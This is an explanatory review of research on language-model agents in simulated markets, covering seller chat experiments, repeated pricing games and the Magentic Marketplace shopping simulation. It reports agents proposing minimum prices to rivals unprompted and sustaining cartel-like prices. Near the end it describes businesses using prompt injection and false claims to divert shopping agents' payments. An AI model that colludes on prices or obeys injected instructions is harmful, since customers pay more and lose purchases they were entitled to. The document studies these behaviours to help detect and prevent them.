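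The ranking of models also has problems. Some games appear among the examples for two different models, so different models played in the same game, and a model's score may depend on which others were there to reply. A model that writes more also gives the scorer more to object to. In addition, o3 scored games in which it was a player.

Agrawal and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, as a judge. It scored each seller's reasoning for coordination from 1 to 4, without access to the messages. To check the judge, they had it score 500 rounds ten times each. Agreement between the repeated scores was 0.95 (Krippendorff's alpha), where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge is therefore consistent, but it could still be mistaking ordinary patience for coordination every time.

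Comparing a model's labels with those of human readers is more informative. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) had two people label 100 notes that agents wrote in a simulated asset market, and compared their labels with those of GPT-5.4 mini. The model found every note that either person had labelled as about punishing a rival, though a quarter of the notes it flagged for this were false alarms. But it found only 37 percent of the notes in which people saw an agent working out its rival's strategy. So a judge that is adequate for one question can be poor for another. Mazur's scores would be easier to interpret if people had labelled a sample of the games, with separate labels for agreements among sellers and deals between a seller and a buyer.

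The message channel itself may have prompted some of the talk. Real competitors have legitimate things to discuss, such as technical standards or a shared delivery problem. The goods in these markets have no quality or delivery date, so sellers have almost nothing to write about except prices. Agrawal and colleagues expected capable models to take the channel as "an implicit nudge" towards collusion, and they asked every seller in every round to plan a message and then write one, though the seller could leave it empty. Mazur's instructions described each agent as "solely" an execution algorithm, with risk checks handled elsewhere, which may have discouraged the models from considering the law. Researchers could test the effect of the channel by giving sellers another reason to write, such as a shipment to share, and counting how often they still discussed prices. Mazur proposes adding an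 explicit instruction to obey antitrust law.

### From messages to working cartels

The messages are the main evidence that survives these objections. Models from several companies proposed minimum prices to their competitors in plain words, without being told to. A scorer's errors can't explain that, since anyone can read the quotations. The messages also matter outside the laboratory because, as Tran and Yu point out, competition law is directed at agreements between people. A company might have trouble explaining such messages from its own agent, whether or not they raised the price. Given the missing controls, though, the experiments can't show how often agents would make these proposals in a channel with another purpose.

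Evidence that the proposals worked is much weaker. One basic check is whether sellers did what they had announced. The protocol in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* has sellers choose an announcement from a short list before they act, and defines a seller's commitment rate as

κ = (rounds in which the seller acted as announced) / (rounds in which it made an announcement)

A high rate of kept promises doesn't by itself show that the promises are informative. If a seller promises to ask at least $95 in ten rounds and does so in nine, κ is 0.9. But if it would ask at least $95 in nine rounds out of ten whatever it said, the others learn nothing from the promise. The protocol therefore compares κ with the rate expected if announcements and actions were unrelated, which game theorists call babbling. The same comparison would be possible in both chat experiments, because many of the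 messages name an exact price.

A cartel also has to deal with members who cheat. Tran and Yu argue that high prices amount to collusion only if the other sellers would punish a cheat enough to make cheating unprofitable. They added a message channel to their asset market, in which two informed traders can raise their joint profit by trading less. In the runs where Qwen3-8B, a small open model, could see its rival's orders, a judge found talk of acting together in 71 percent of its messages. But 44 percent proposed trading more, the opposite of what a cartel would want, and only 25 percent proposed trading less, mostly because the asset was worth nothing that period. Across four sets of runs with two small models, no message threatened a rival that traded more than agreed. Larger models may behave differently. Some of Mazur's sellers did complain about rivals' low prices, but a complaint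 alone doesn't cost the rival money.

Human traders also have trouble colluding. In *The Opportunity for Conspiracy in Restraint of Trade*, Isaac and Plott (1981) let traders in a laboratory market conspire. The competitive model still predicted the results well compared with cartel models, although the attempts had measurable effects. Conspirators in a double auction can break an agreement at any moment. They tend to do better when each seller posts one price for a whole period, because nobody can respond to a cheaper rival until the next period. Agrawal and colleagues' market allows each seller one ask per round, which puts it somewhere between the two. Language models can also arrive at high prices without a channel for messages, as Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, where sellers only posted prices.

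## Repeated pricing games: from learning algorithms to language models

In each period of a repeated pricing game, sellers set their prices at the same time and customers divide among them. Sellers don't haggle with customers, so slow bargaining can't be mistaken for collusion, as it could in the double auctions. The researcher can calculate two reference prices, one for sellers that compete and one for sellers that act as a cartel. Economists ran this game with simple learning programs before language models. Most later studies copy the version in Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*.

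### The two reference prices

Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 each to supply. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

Economists call this logit demand. The 2 is the quality of each product. The 0.25, usually written μ, measures how different the products seem to customers, and a smaller μ means that a small price cut attracts more of them. The 1 represents the option of buying nothing, which has quality 0. Seller 1's profit each period is (p₁ − 1) · q₁.

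Suppose seller 1 raises its price slightly. It earns a little more from each of its customers, but it loses customers at a rate of q₁(1 − q₁)/0.25, and each was worth p₁ − 1. The gain and the loss balance when

p₁ − 1 = 0.25 / (1 − q₁)

When both sellers meet this condition, each charges the Nash price of about 1.47, at which neither gains by changing its price alone. Each serves 47 percent of customers and earns 0.223. A single owner of both products would charge more, because many customers who left one product would buy the other. That owner's condition is p − 1 = 0.25 / (1 − 2q), where 1 − 2q is the share of customers who buy nothing. It gives a joint-monopoly price of about 1.92 and a profit of 0.337 per product.

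Calvano and colleagues placed results between these two points with a profit-gain index:

Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (joint-monopoly profit − Nash profit)

If both sellers charge 1.70, each earns 0.304, and the index is (0.304 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.71. The price is only halfway between the two reference prices, but the index is above 0.5 because profit rises quickly at first as the price increases, then levels off near its maximum.

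| Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit | Profit-gain index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 1.70 | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.71 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 1 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 0.412 | 0.201 | 0.73 |
| 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.160 | 0.160 | −0.55 |

The fourth row shows why a cartel is hard to maintain. When its rival charges 1.92, a seller earns the most in the short run by charging 1.66, which raises its profit from 0.337 to 0.412. If the rival responds by charging the Nash price from then on, the undercutter earns at most 0.223 in each later period. Undercutting is then profitable only for a seller that values profit in the next period at less than 39 percent of the same profit now. But if the rival never responds, undercutting is profitable in every period, and a seller that keeps charging 1.92 is making a mistake. High prices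 can therefore come from fear of retaliation or from a failure to notice that a lower price would earn more.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns from rewards without any model of the market. The program keeps a table with an estimate, Q, of the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given the prices that both sellers charged last time. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give the rule for updating an estimate after each period:

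new Q = 0.85 · old Q + 0.15 · (profit + 0.95 · best Q in the new situation)

With an old estimate of 5.00, a profit of 0.30 and a best estimate of 6.00 in the new situation, the new estimate is 4.25 + 0.15 · 6.00, or 5.15. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to test it, and does so less often over time.

The programs consistently learned to charge more than the Nash price, although they could not communicate. In *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, Schildknecht (2026) translated the original code into another programming language and confirmed profit gains of 70 to 90 percent. Two sellers would earn that much by charging roughly 1.70 to 1.80 each. According to the journal's summary, Calvano and colleagues found the result robust to differences in cost or demand, the number of sellers and several kinds of uncertainty.

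To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one trained program to undercut the other, then let both choose freely again. The rival cut its price too, and after a limited period of punishment both gradually returned to high prices. The rival would have had no reason to react if the programs had merely failed to discover that undercutting pays. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) applied the test to a market with varying demand and found that the expected loss from any undercut exceeded the expected gain. Such retaliation is the best evidence that the high prices were collusive, and researchers can get it only in an environment where they can force prices.

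### How far the result reaches

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) doubted in *Artificial Collusion* that such programs would collude in practice, partly because training takes so long. Calvano's programs finished learning only once their preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 270 years for that stretch alone. A competitor could also exploit a program that had learned a fixed response.

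Their other objection is that prices may look collusive only because the programs explored too little. The forced-undercutting test partly answers this, since a program that retaliates has learned to do more than repeat one price. But the test doesn't show that the program would retaliate sensibly against a rival it hadn't trained with. Later work on Q-learning, which Cahyono cites, found that collusion is fragile with a new rival because each program has adapted to the one it trained with. Keppo and colleagues found something similar when they paired trained Q-learners with a language model. In 1,000 periods the two never settled on a stable price, and in the last period the cheaper seller charged 1.51 on average if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 1.58 if it was still learning.

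In the German petrol study by Assad and colleagues, margins in small local markets rose only where every station adopted pricing software, as one would expect if the programs must respond to each other to keep prices up. This makes it less likely that the laboratory result is peculiar to Q-learning. But the study can't confirm Calvano's mechanism, because the researchers did not know which algorithms the stations used and could not force one to undercut its rivals. In the two-seller game, a margin 40 percent above the Nash margin means a price of 1.66 and a profit-gain index of 0.61. The petrol stations' rise of almost 40 percent can't be converted into an index this way, because that would require their true costs and a reliable estimate of how many drivers go elsewhere when a station raises its price.

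### Language models and the wording of their instructions

Language models avoid the training problem because they already have general knowledge. Fish and colleagues had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 play Calvano's game in runs of 300 periods. The program gave each agent its cost, both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, and its own sales and profits over the same periods. It did not give the agents the demand formula or tell them that their rival was a computer. After each period, each agent wrote down plans and insights, which the program showed to that agent in the next period. The agents could not send each other messages. The researchers chose GPT-4 because, of the models tested, it did best as the only seller, so its prices in the main experiment are less likely to have come from an inability to find a profitable price.

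The researchers tested two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore. The first added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability", and the second that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Over the last 50 periods, prices were above the Nash price with both prompts, but they were clearly higher with the first, sometimes exceeding even the joint-monopoly price. Profits with the first prompt were close to the joint-monopoly level. When asked, agents given the first prompt also said that a lower price usually sells more, so the second prompt probably worked by drawing attention to undercutting, not by providing new information.

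Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' written plans affected their prices. They returned to an earlier point in a run, deleted the agent's notes, inserted a sentence about avoiding price wars and asked for a new price. Over 3,024 trials, prices were 0.039 higher than in the original runs. Inserting sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. Deleting the notes can't explain changes in both directions, so the inserted sentences must have affected prices. The effect is modest, less than a tenth of the gap between the Nash and joint-monopoly prices.

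The evidence of retaliation is weaker than Calvano's. After a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent cut its own in the next period by about 1 cent on average with the first wording, and by 0.2 cents with the second. Some of the response carried over into later periods, which Fish and colleagues describe as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments. But retaliation this mild would not deter undercutting. If a rival permanently cut its price to 1.66, a seller at 1.92 would eventually come down by only about 5 cents. The rival would then earn about 0.39 per period, still well above the 0.337 from cooperating. These figures are averages over the agents' ordinary price movements, and a large cut might draw a sharper response. Researchers could measure that directly by forcing one agent to undercut.

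The main findings held when the researchers used GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning. Other changes of wording matter too. *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* reports that outcomes in a similar game differed between English and Portuguese.

Keppo and colleagues tested an explicit instruction to avoid collusion, with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as both sellers. Without the instruction, two agents told to value future profit charged 2.31 on average. That is above the joint-monopoly price of 1.92, and it loses so many customers that the sellers' profit-gain index is only about 0.14. With the instruction, the agents charged 1.04, barely above cost. At that price they earn about a tenth of what competing sellers earn at the Nash price, so a business using the instruction might soon remove it. The instruction did stop the agents from charging high prices, but they seem to have equated competition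 with selling at cost, which is wrong when customers see the two products as different.

### More sellers and different models

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing games with three to eight agents. Each agent was told to maximise its own profit, and all faced the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". This is explicit collusion of the kind seen among sellers in double auctions. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers.

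Anthropic counts the matching as collusion too, but sellers with equal costs can also end up at the same price by competing. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) has examples of both. Lee put four sellers into Calvano's game, which lowers the Nash price to 1.33 and raises the joint-monopoly price to 2.05. In most markets that settled, all four sellers charged the same price to the cent. But among markets with only DeepSeek agents, half ended close to the Nash price after a series of one-cent cuts, and the rest ended higher, some near the joint-monopoly price. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the price level with the Nash price, which Anthropic does not report.

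Lee mainly asked whether sellers using different models would collude less. He used a cheap model from each of four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. All ran with little or no reasoning, and their instructions were a shortened form of the first wording in Fish and colleagues' experiment, the one that produced higher prices. He ran each combination of models 20 times, for 200 periods per run. The table shows averages over the last 50 periods. A market counts as settled if prices changed in no more than five of those periods.

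| Four sellers | Profit-gain index | Average price | Markets that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 of 20 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
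| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 of 20 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 of 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT-only markets show why researchers need to look at price as well as profit. In most of these markets, prices had drifted far above the joint-monopoly level and driven customers away, but the profit index of −0.15 might suggest fierce competition. The agents' plans contained no profit calculations, only rules for staying close to their rivals' prices.

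Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. Lee argues that mixed markets differ from one another because Gemini starts with high prices and stops cutting them early, which keeps prices up for everyone. The results fit this explanation, but only the market with one of each model differs significantly from its single-model counterparts after correcting for the number of comparisons, and only on one of his two tests.

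The evidence about who profits is better. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, DeepSeek charged 1.79 on average and Gemini 1.85. DeepSeek earned more in 14 of 20 runs and Gemini in one. Across all six pairings, DeepSeek did best, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee compares Gemini to a price leader, a firm that keeps its price high while others charge slightly less and take its customers. An investigator looking for the firm that raised prices would find one that gained relatively little from doing so.

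### Collusion or failure to explore

Four of the 20 Gemini-only markets stayed at 3.00, the price that every Gemini agent charged in the first period. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave. But each was earning about 0.034, less than half the Nash profit, so even a sensible cartel would not have chosen 3.00. A seller that alone cut its price to 2.00 would have earned about 0.49, some fourteen times as much. Den Boer and colleagues suspected this failure in Q-learning, and the profit figures leave little doubt that it happened here.

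Lower prices can persist for the same reason. After the first 30 periods, a Gemini agent that a rival had just undercut lowered its own price in the next period only 22 percent of the time, and a Claude agent 18 percent. A seller that experimented with lower prices would often have escaped punishment. Lee calls the high prices in these markets collusion. Customers pay them whatever the reason, but the reason matters to someone trying to prevent them. Agents that fear retaliation might keep charging high prices even after learning the demand formula, while agents that have failed to explore might cut their prices as soon as they learn it.

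The agents may have based their first prices on the limits in the prompt. Lee told them that prices must lie between 0 and 5, and every Claude agent opened at 2.50, the middle of that range. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00, the midpoint between the cost of 1 and the upper limit. If this is how they chose, lowering the upper limit to 4 should lead Claude agents to open at 2.00 and Gemini agents at 2.50, and perhaps change the final prices. Lee used only one range, so this explanation is untested.

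Cahyono had a similar problem when he replaced sellers in a two-seller pilot. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna with the first of Fish and colleagues' prompt wordings. He counted a market as collusive once both sellers had twice charged between 1.70 and 2.31. Three of five markets reached that point within 30 periods, and the other two stayed above the joint-monopoly price. He then ran three versions of each collusive market for ten more periods. Across the three markets, prices stayed in the range in all 30 periods with the original sellers, but were in it in only 9 of 30 with one seller replaced by a new agent and 1 of 30 with both replaced.

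The new agents opened near the price ceiling mentioned in their instructions, far above what a cartel would charge, so prices left the collusive range by rising. These numbers therefore don't show that replacing a colluding agent restores competition. Cahyono concluded that the game couldn't show whether collusion survives a change of sellers, because new agents did not start from competitive prices.

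### Choosing the right benchmark

In theory, more sellers make collusion harder, because each gains more customers by undercutting. Keppo and colleagues tested this with two to five copies of a DeepSeek-R1 model small enough to run on their own computers. With two, three, four and five sellers, they report prices 22, 36, 11 and 3 percent above the competitive level. All four percentages are measured against 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers. With more sellers, the Nash price falls, and the joint-monopoly price rises because there are more products to choose from. The table shows the comparison recalculated from the same demand formula. Its last column assumes that every seller charges the average price.

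| Sellers | Average price | Nash price | Joint-monopoly price | Price above Nash | Profit-gain index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% | 0.36 |

Three sellers charged almost exactly the joint-monopoly price. Adding a fourth and fifth lowered prices, but they stayed well above the competitive level. The figure of 1.51 is the lowest of the five sellers' prices in the final period, so the average was higher. Keppo and colleagues say collusion failed to emerge with five sellers because the market never met their test for stability, which requires all prices to stay within 5 percent of the lowest for 100 periods. Sellers who all charge high prices can still fail that test if their prices differ too much.

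The correct benchmark also changes one of their findings about unlike sellers. With DeepSeek-R1, the average price fell from 1.80 to 1.62 when an agent that valued future profit was paired with one told to care only about the present, and to 1.58 when one agent could not see its rival's prices. Pairing a larger and a smaller version of the model barely changed the price, at 1.78. Keppo and colleagues conclude that some differences between sellers weaken collusion, and that GPT-5 mini follows the same pattern, because its average price fell from 2.31 to 2.00 in the first case and 2.09 in the second. But all three GPT-5 mini prices are above 1.92, the price a perfect cartel would charge. If both sellers charge the average, the profit-gain index rises from 0.14 to 0.96 in the first case and 0.83 in the second, so the sellers come closer to a perfect cartel's profit even though customers pay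 less.

### What the sellers can see

A seller can retaliate against a price cut only if it notices one. Keppo and colleagues work this into the condition for a stable cartel. Let C be a seller's profit from cooperating, D its profit from undercutting once and N the Nash profit, and suppose that the rival detects an undercut with probability ρ. Cooperation is then worthwhile only if the seller values next period's profit, relative to this period's, at no less than

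(D − C) / (D − C + ρ · (C − N))

If each firm earns 0.337 per period from colluding, 0.412 from undercutting its rival and 0.223 from competing, collusion is sustainable only when the discount factor is at least 0.39, assuming the rival always notices a price cut. This threshold rises to 0.56 if the rival notices half the time and 0.87 if it notices one time in ten. In one run with unequal information, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at about 1.60. The other agent tried a higher price, got no response and settled at 1.55, just below its rival's price.

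In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a stricter version of the game in which the products are identical, so the cheapest seller attracts the customers and competition should push prices close to cost. Language-model agents could still keep prices higher when they saw the full price history, including their rivals' prices, and chose a new price every period. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents saw only summaries of their own profits and periodically chose a set of probabilities from which their prices were drawn. The two set-ups differ in both what the agents saw and how they set prices, so the comparison doesn't show which matters more, but it does show that how a company connects a model to its shop can matter as much as the model itself.

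All the benchmarks in Calvano's game depend on μ, which measures how different the products seem to customers. At μ = 0.25, two sellers charging 1.47 are competing as hard as theory predicts. If μ were 0.10, customers would switch more readily, the Nash price would be 1.20, and the same two sellers at 1.47 would have a profit-gain index of almost 0.5. The researcher knows μ because it is set in the program. In a real market, researchers would have to estimate it from sales, and a modest error could make competing sellers appear to be colluding.

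## Magentic Marketplace: search, conversation and many sellers

Magentic Marketplace is an open-source program that Microsoft published in October 2025. An AI agent represents each customer and has to find sellers, question them and choose one to pay, whereas in Calvano's game a formula decides how many customers buy from each seller. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) used the program to simulate two markets, one for Mexican restaurants and one for contractors.

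Agents can take five actions. A customer's agent first searches for businesses and gets back their names and short descriptions. It can then message them in ordinary language, for instance to ask whether a restaurant has parking. A business's agent can reply with a message or send an order proposal, which lists items, quantities and prices. The customer's agent buys by paying for a proposal. Agents use the fifth action to collect messages that have arrived. Only customers' agents can search, so a business has to wait for a customer to contact it.

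### A best match for every customer

The agents converse freely, but the researchers generate the data about the customers and businesses. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. For each customer, the program creates three businesses that sell those items among others, sets their prices at random and gives only some of them the right features. The researchers can therefore work out the cheapest suitable business for every customer, which is impossible in a market for real goods such as Project Deal. Each market has a larger version with 100 customers and 300 businesses, and a smaller one with 33 and 99.

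They score each purchase by the customer's utility:

U = V · F − P

P is the price paid. F is 1 if the purchase includes every item and feature the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. V is the value of having the request met, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. They tell each agent to meet all the requirements at the lowest price. Consumer welfare is the sum of all customers' utilities.

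One sample customer wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Suppose the plate costs $10.99 on average, which makes V $21.98, and three restaurants sell it:

| Restaurant | Price | Features | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $9.50 | Both | $12.48 |
| B | $8.50 | No live music | −$8.50 |
| C | $12.00 | Both | $9.98 |

The best choice is A. An agent that looks only at menus and picks at random gains $4.65 on average. One that chooses by price alone picks B and loses $8.50. One that picks at random between the two suitable restaurants gains $11.23 on average. Bansal and colleagues calculated these three baselines for the whole market.

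An unsuitable purchase lowers the measure far more than an expensive one. Choosing C instead of A lowers it by $2.50, while choosing B instead of A lowers it by $20.98. The measure also counts only customers' gains, so it rises when a customer pays less for the same meal, whereas the surplus in Smith's market would stay the same.

Real requests usually leave more to the agent's discretion. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models the same choices between New York hotels without telling them how to weigh price against quality. GPT-5.4 chose rooms averaging $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini chose rooms averaging $393. In Magentic Marketplace, such a difference would count as a mistake by one of the models, because the formula does not allow for differences in taste.

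### Perfect and realistic search

Bansal and colleagues varied the quality of search to separate finding a seller from choosing one. With "perfect search", the program gives the customer's agent the three businesses that best match the request, and the agent only has to ask about details and decide. With "lexical search", the agent writes its own query and receives pages of ten businesses, matched on their menus. They ran each experiment five times.

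With perfect search, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. They did better than a random choice among suitable businesses, so they must have considered price to some extent.

With lexical search, the proprietary models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic beat the two weaker baselines but not the one that chose at random among suitable businesses. An agent that always bought from a suitable business would match that baseline unless it tended to pick expensive ones. These agents therefore probably made some unsuitable purchases or sometimes bought nothing.

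The performance of open models generally fell more when search became harder, although OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20b beat GPT-4o in the restaurant market under both kinds of search. Alibaba's Qwen3-14b did badly under both. It sometimes stopped before paying and sometimes made many purchases without comparing them.

### More results, lower welfare

A second experiment kept lexical search and raised the number of results from 3 to 100. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a shorter article about the same research, gives approximate figures for the restaurant market, where the highest possible welfare was about 2,200. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

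| Model | Welfare, 3 results | Welfare, 100 results | Messages per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | 5–10 throughout |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 5–10 throughout |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | 5, rising to over 110 |
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 | Rising to about 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 10–15 throughout |

Every model did worse with more results. Bansal and colleagues call this a paradox of choice, in which people choose badly, or not at all, when they have too many attractive options. But few of the extra options here can have been attractive, because the program creates only three businesses for each customer's order and no customer's order is contained in another's. GPT-5 achieved about 90 percent of the possible welfare with three results, so the first three must usually have included a good match. The other 97 could add little except businesses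 to rule out. The experiment is therefore better evidence that irrelevant results distract agents than that agents choose badly among many good offers. A researcher could test the second possibility by generating 20 suitable businesses per customer at different prices.

The result also doesn't contradict the economic argument for shopping agents. In the theoretical model of *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026), easier and more informative search helps consumers find promising options and avoid poor matches. A longer list of results may be easy to get, but it isn't more informative if most of the added results are irrelevant.

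Microsoft suggests that the models may have trouble using long texts. A longer list also gives them more candidates to compare, and *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested the two effects separately. Models had to pick the one correct answer from between 5 and 160 candidates, and their accuracy fell steadily as candidates were added. Padding the prompt with up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text did much less harm. It lowered the accuracy of the small open model Llama 3.1 8B by at most 8.5 percentage points on a medical task and not at all on a question-answering task. The models were also biased towards candidates near the start of the list. When Lin and colleagues had Llama compare candidates in small groups, or combined its answers from several shuffled lists, accuracy with 160 candidates rose by about 20 points. A shopping agent could also compare search results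 in small groups before it contacts anyone.

### The first proposal

Every model that managed to complete purchases strongly favoured the first proposal it received. These are the figures that Microsoft gives for five of them:

| Model | Bought from first | Bought from second | Bought from third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4b | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
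| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

GPT-4.1 had the weakest preference, but in the contractor market it still took the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent.

All these percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, so they probably rest on about 15 purchases per model. That is enough to show that the preference is real for the models in the table, but too few to measure its size. A buyer choosing at random among three proposals would take the first at least 12 times in fewer than one in 3,000 sets of 15 purchases. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first, but moving a single purchase from the first business to the third would have changed Claude's ratio from 14:1 to 13:2. GPT-4.1's ratio, 4.5:1, is well below the reported range.

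They also describe this as an advantage for speed "over quality", which is harder to establish. They used three identical businesses in a related test of search rankings, but don't specify how early and late proposals differed in price or quality. If the proposals were identical too, accepting the first was sensible because waiting could not have produced a better one. The results can show that agents sacrifice quality for speed only if the later proposals were better.

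Even then, the loss may be small if the agent checks the features. In the flautas example, an agent that accepts the first suitable proposal gains $11.23 on average, or 90 percent of the best result, while an agent that accepts the first proposal without checking gains $4.65, or 37 percent. Checking may explain how GPT-4.1 and Gemini came so close to the highest possible welfare with perfect search despite favouring early proposals. They may also have compared prices by message before anyone sent a proposal.

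A researcher could measure the value of speed by gradually lowering the price of the last proposal until the agent waits for it. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures the effect of marketing claims in a similar way, as the extra price each claim can offset. If agents gave up $0.20 on an $11 meal by not waiting, businesses would have little reason to compete on response time, but if they gave up $5, a fast reply could be worth more to a restaurant than a better menu.

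### Models, prompts or message delivery

Bansal and colleagues suggest that the preference may reflect a deeper limitation in how language models handle decisions over time, because models from several companies share it. But the models also shared a marketplace and a basic agent design, and a cause in either would produce the same pattern. There is some evidence from another market that early offers influence language models. In the double auction, Struski and colleagues found that the first offer also pulled the other side's opening offers towards it. But that result is about the offers traders make, so it doesn't show that an early offer makes them stop looking.

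A general preference for whatever comes first can't explain the results of the search-ranking test. When GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash received a list of three identical businesses, they chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4b chose the last business on the list in 57 percent of restaurant searches and 67 percent of contractor searches, yet it always accepted the first proposal.

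A search returns all its results at once, while proposals reach the agent one at a time. An agent with only one proposal must either accept it or wait, without knowing how long, for others that may never come. If it accepts immediately, the early proposal wins without being compared with any other.

Two later studies in which models see all the options together support the same conclusion. Kireyev showed models each pair of hotels in both orders. Only five small, open models out of 28 picked the first hotel almost regardless of what it offered, doing so 88 to 100 percent of the time. The other 23 responded to the hotels' features, though some still favoured one position. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents chose songs from randomly ordered lists, and most models showed little preference for any position, and less than people did. *A Cue's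 Hidden Price*, however, reports that AI shoppers strongly preferred options listed first, so showing everything together doesn't always remove the problem.

None of these studies repeats the proposal test with newer models, and Kireyev doesn't test agents that hold conversations. Their results make message delivery a likely cause but don't rule out the others. The prompt seems a less likely cause, since an instruction to find the lowest price should encourage comparison, but Bansal and colleagues don't report testing other wordings.

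Two changes to the program would help settle the question. First, the marketplace could hold the proposals until all three were ready, then deliver them together in random order. If the preference disappeared, delivering them one by one had caused it. Second, the marketplace could still deliver the proposals separately but tell the agent that three were coming. If the agent then waited, its earlier haste was probably a reasonable response to uncertainty. If it still bought immediately, it would be showing the limitation that Bansal and colleagues suspect.

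### Manipulative descriptions

Businesses in Magentic Marketplace write their own descriptions, so a dishonest business can use them to influence customers' agents. Bansal and colleagues tested false credentials, false claims of popularity, attempts to frighten customers away from competitors, and a milder and a stronger form of prompt injection (text disguised as instructions to the model). They compared each tactic with an honest description.

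Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, though the stronger prompt injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b were highly vulnerable, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. False credentials and invented popularity also worked on GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b.

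Newer models can still be vulnerable to the simpler tactics. In the shopping tests of *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), claims of popularity reduced the accuracy of every model tested, including Gemini 3 Pro, by 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points. Changing the position of options moved Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by only two points, so a test of list order alone would have made it look reliable.

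Researchers can't tell from the payments in Magentic Marketplace how a manipulation worked. A false award might convince an agent that a restaurant is better, or it might only lead the agent to contact that restaurant first. In the second case, the restaurant might also send the first proposal and win because the agent tends to accept early proposals. Researchers could separate these effects by having the program contact every business at the same time and randomise the order in which proposals arrive.

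### Tracing a bad purchase

A one-item auction could not have revealed most of these problems. In a sealed-bid auction, nobody has to search for the item, and a bidder gains nothing by answering quickly or describing itself well. In Magentic Marketplace, agents have to choose a seller, and they made mistakes in doing so.

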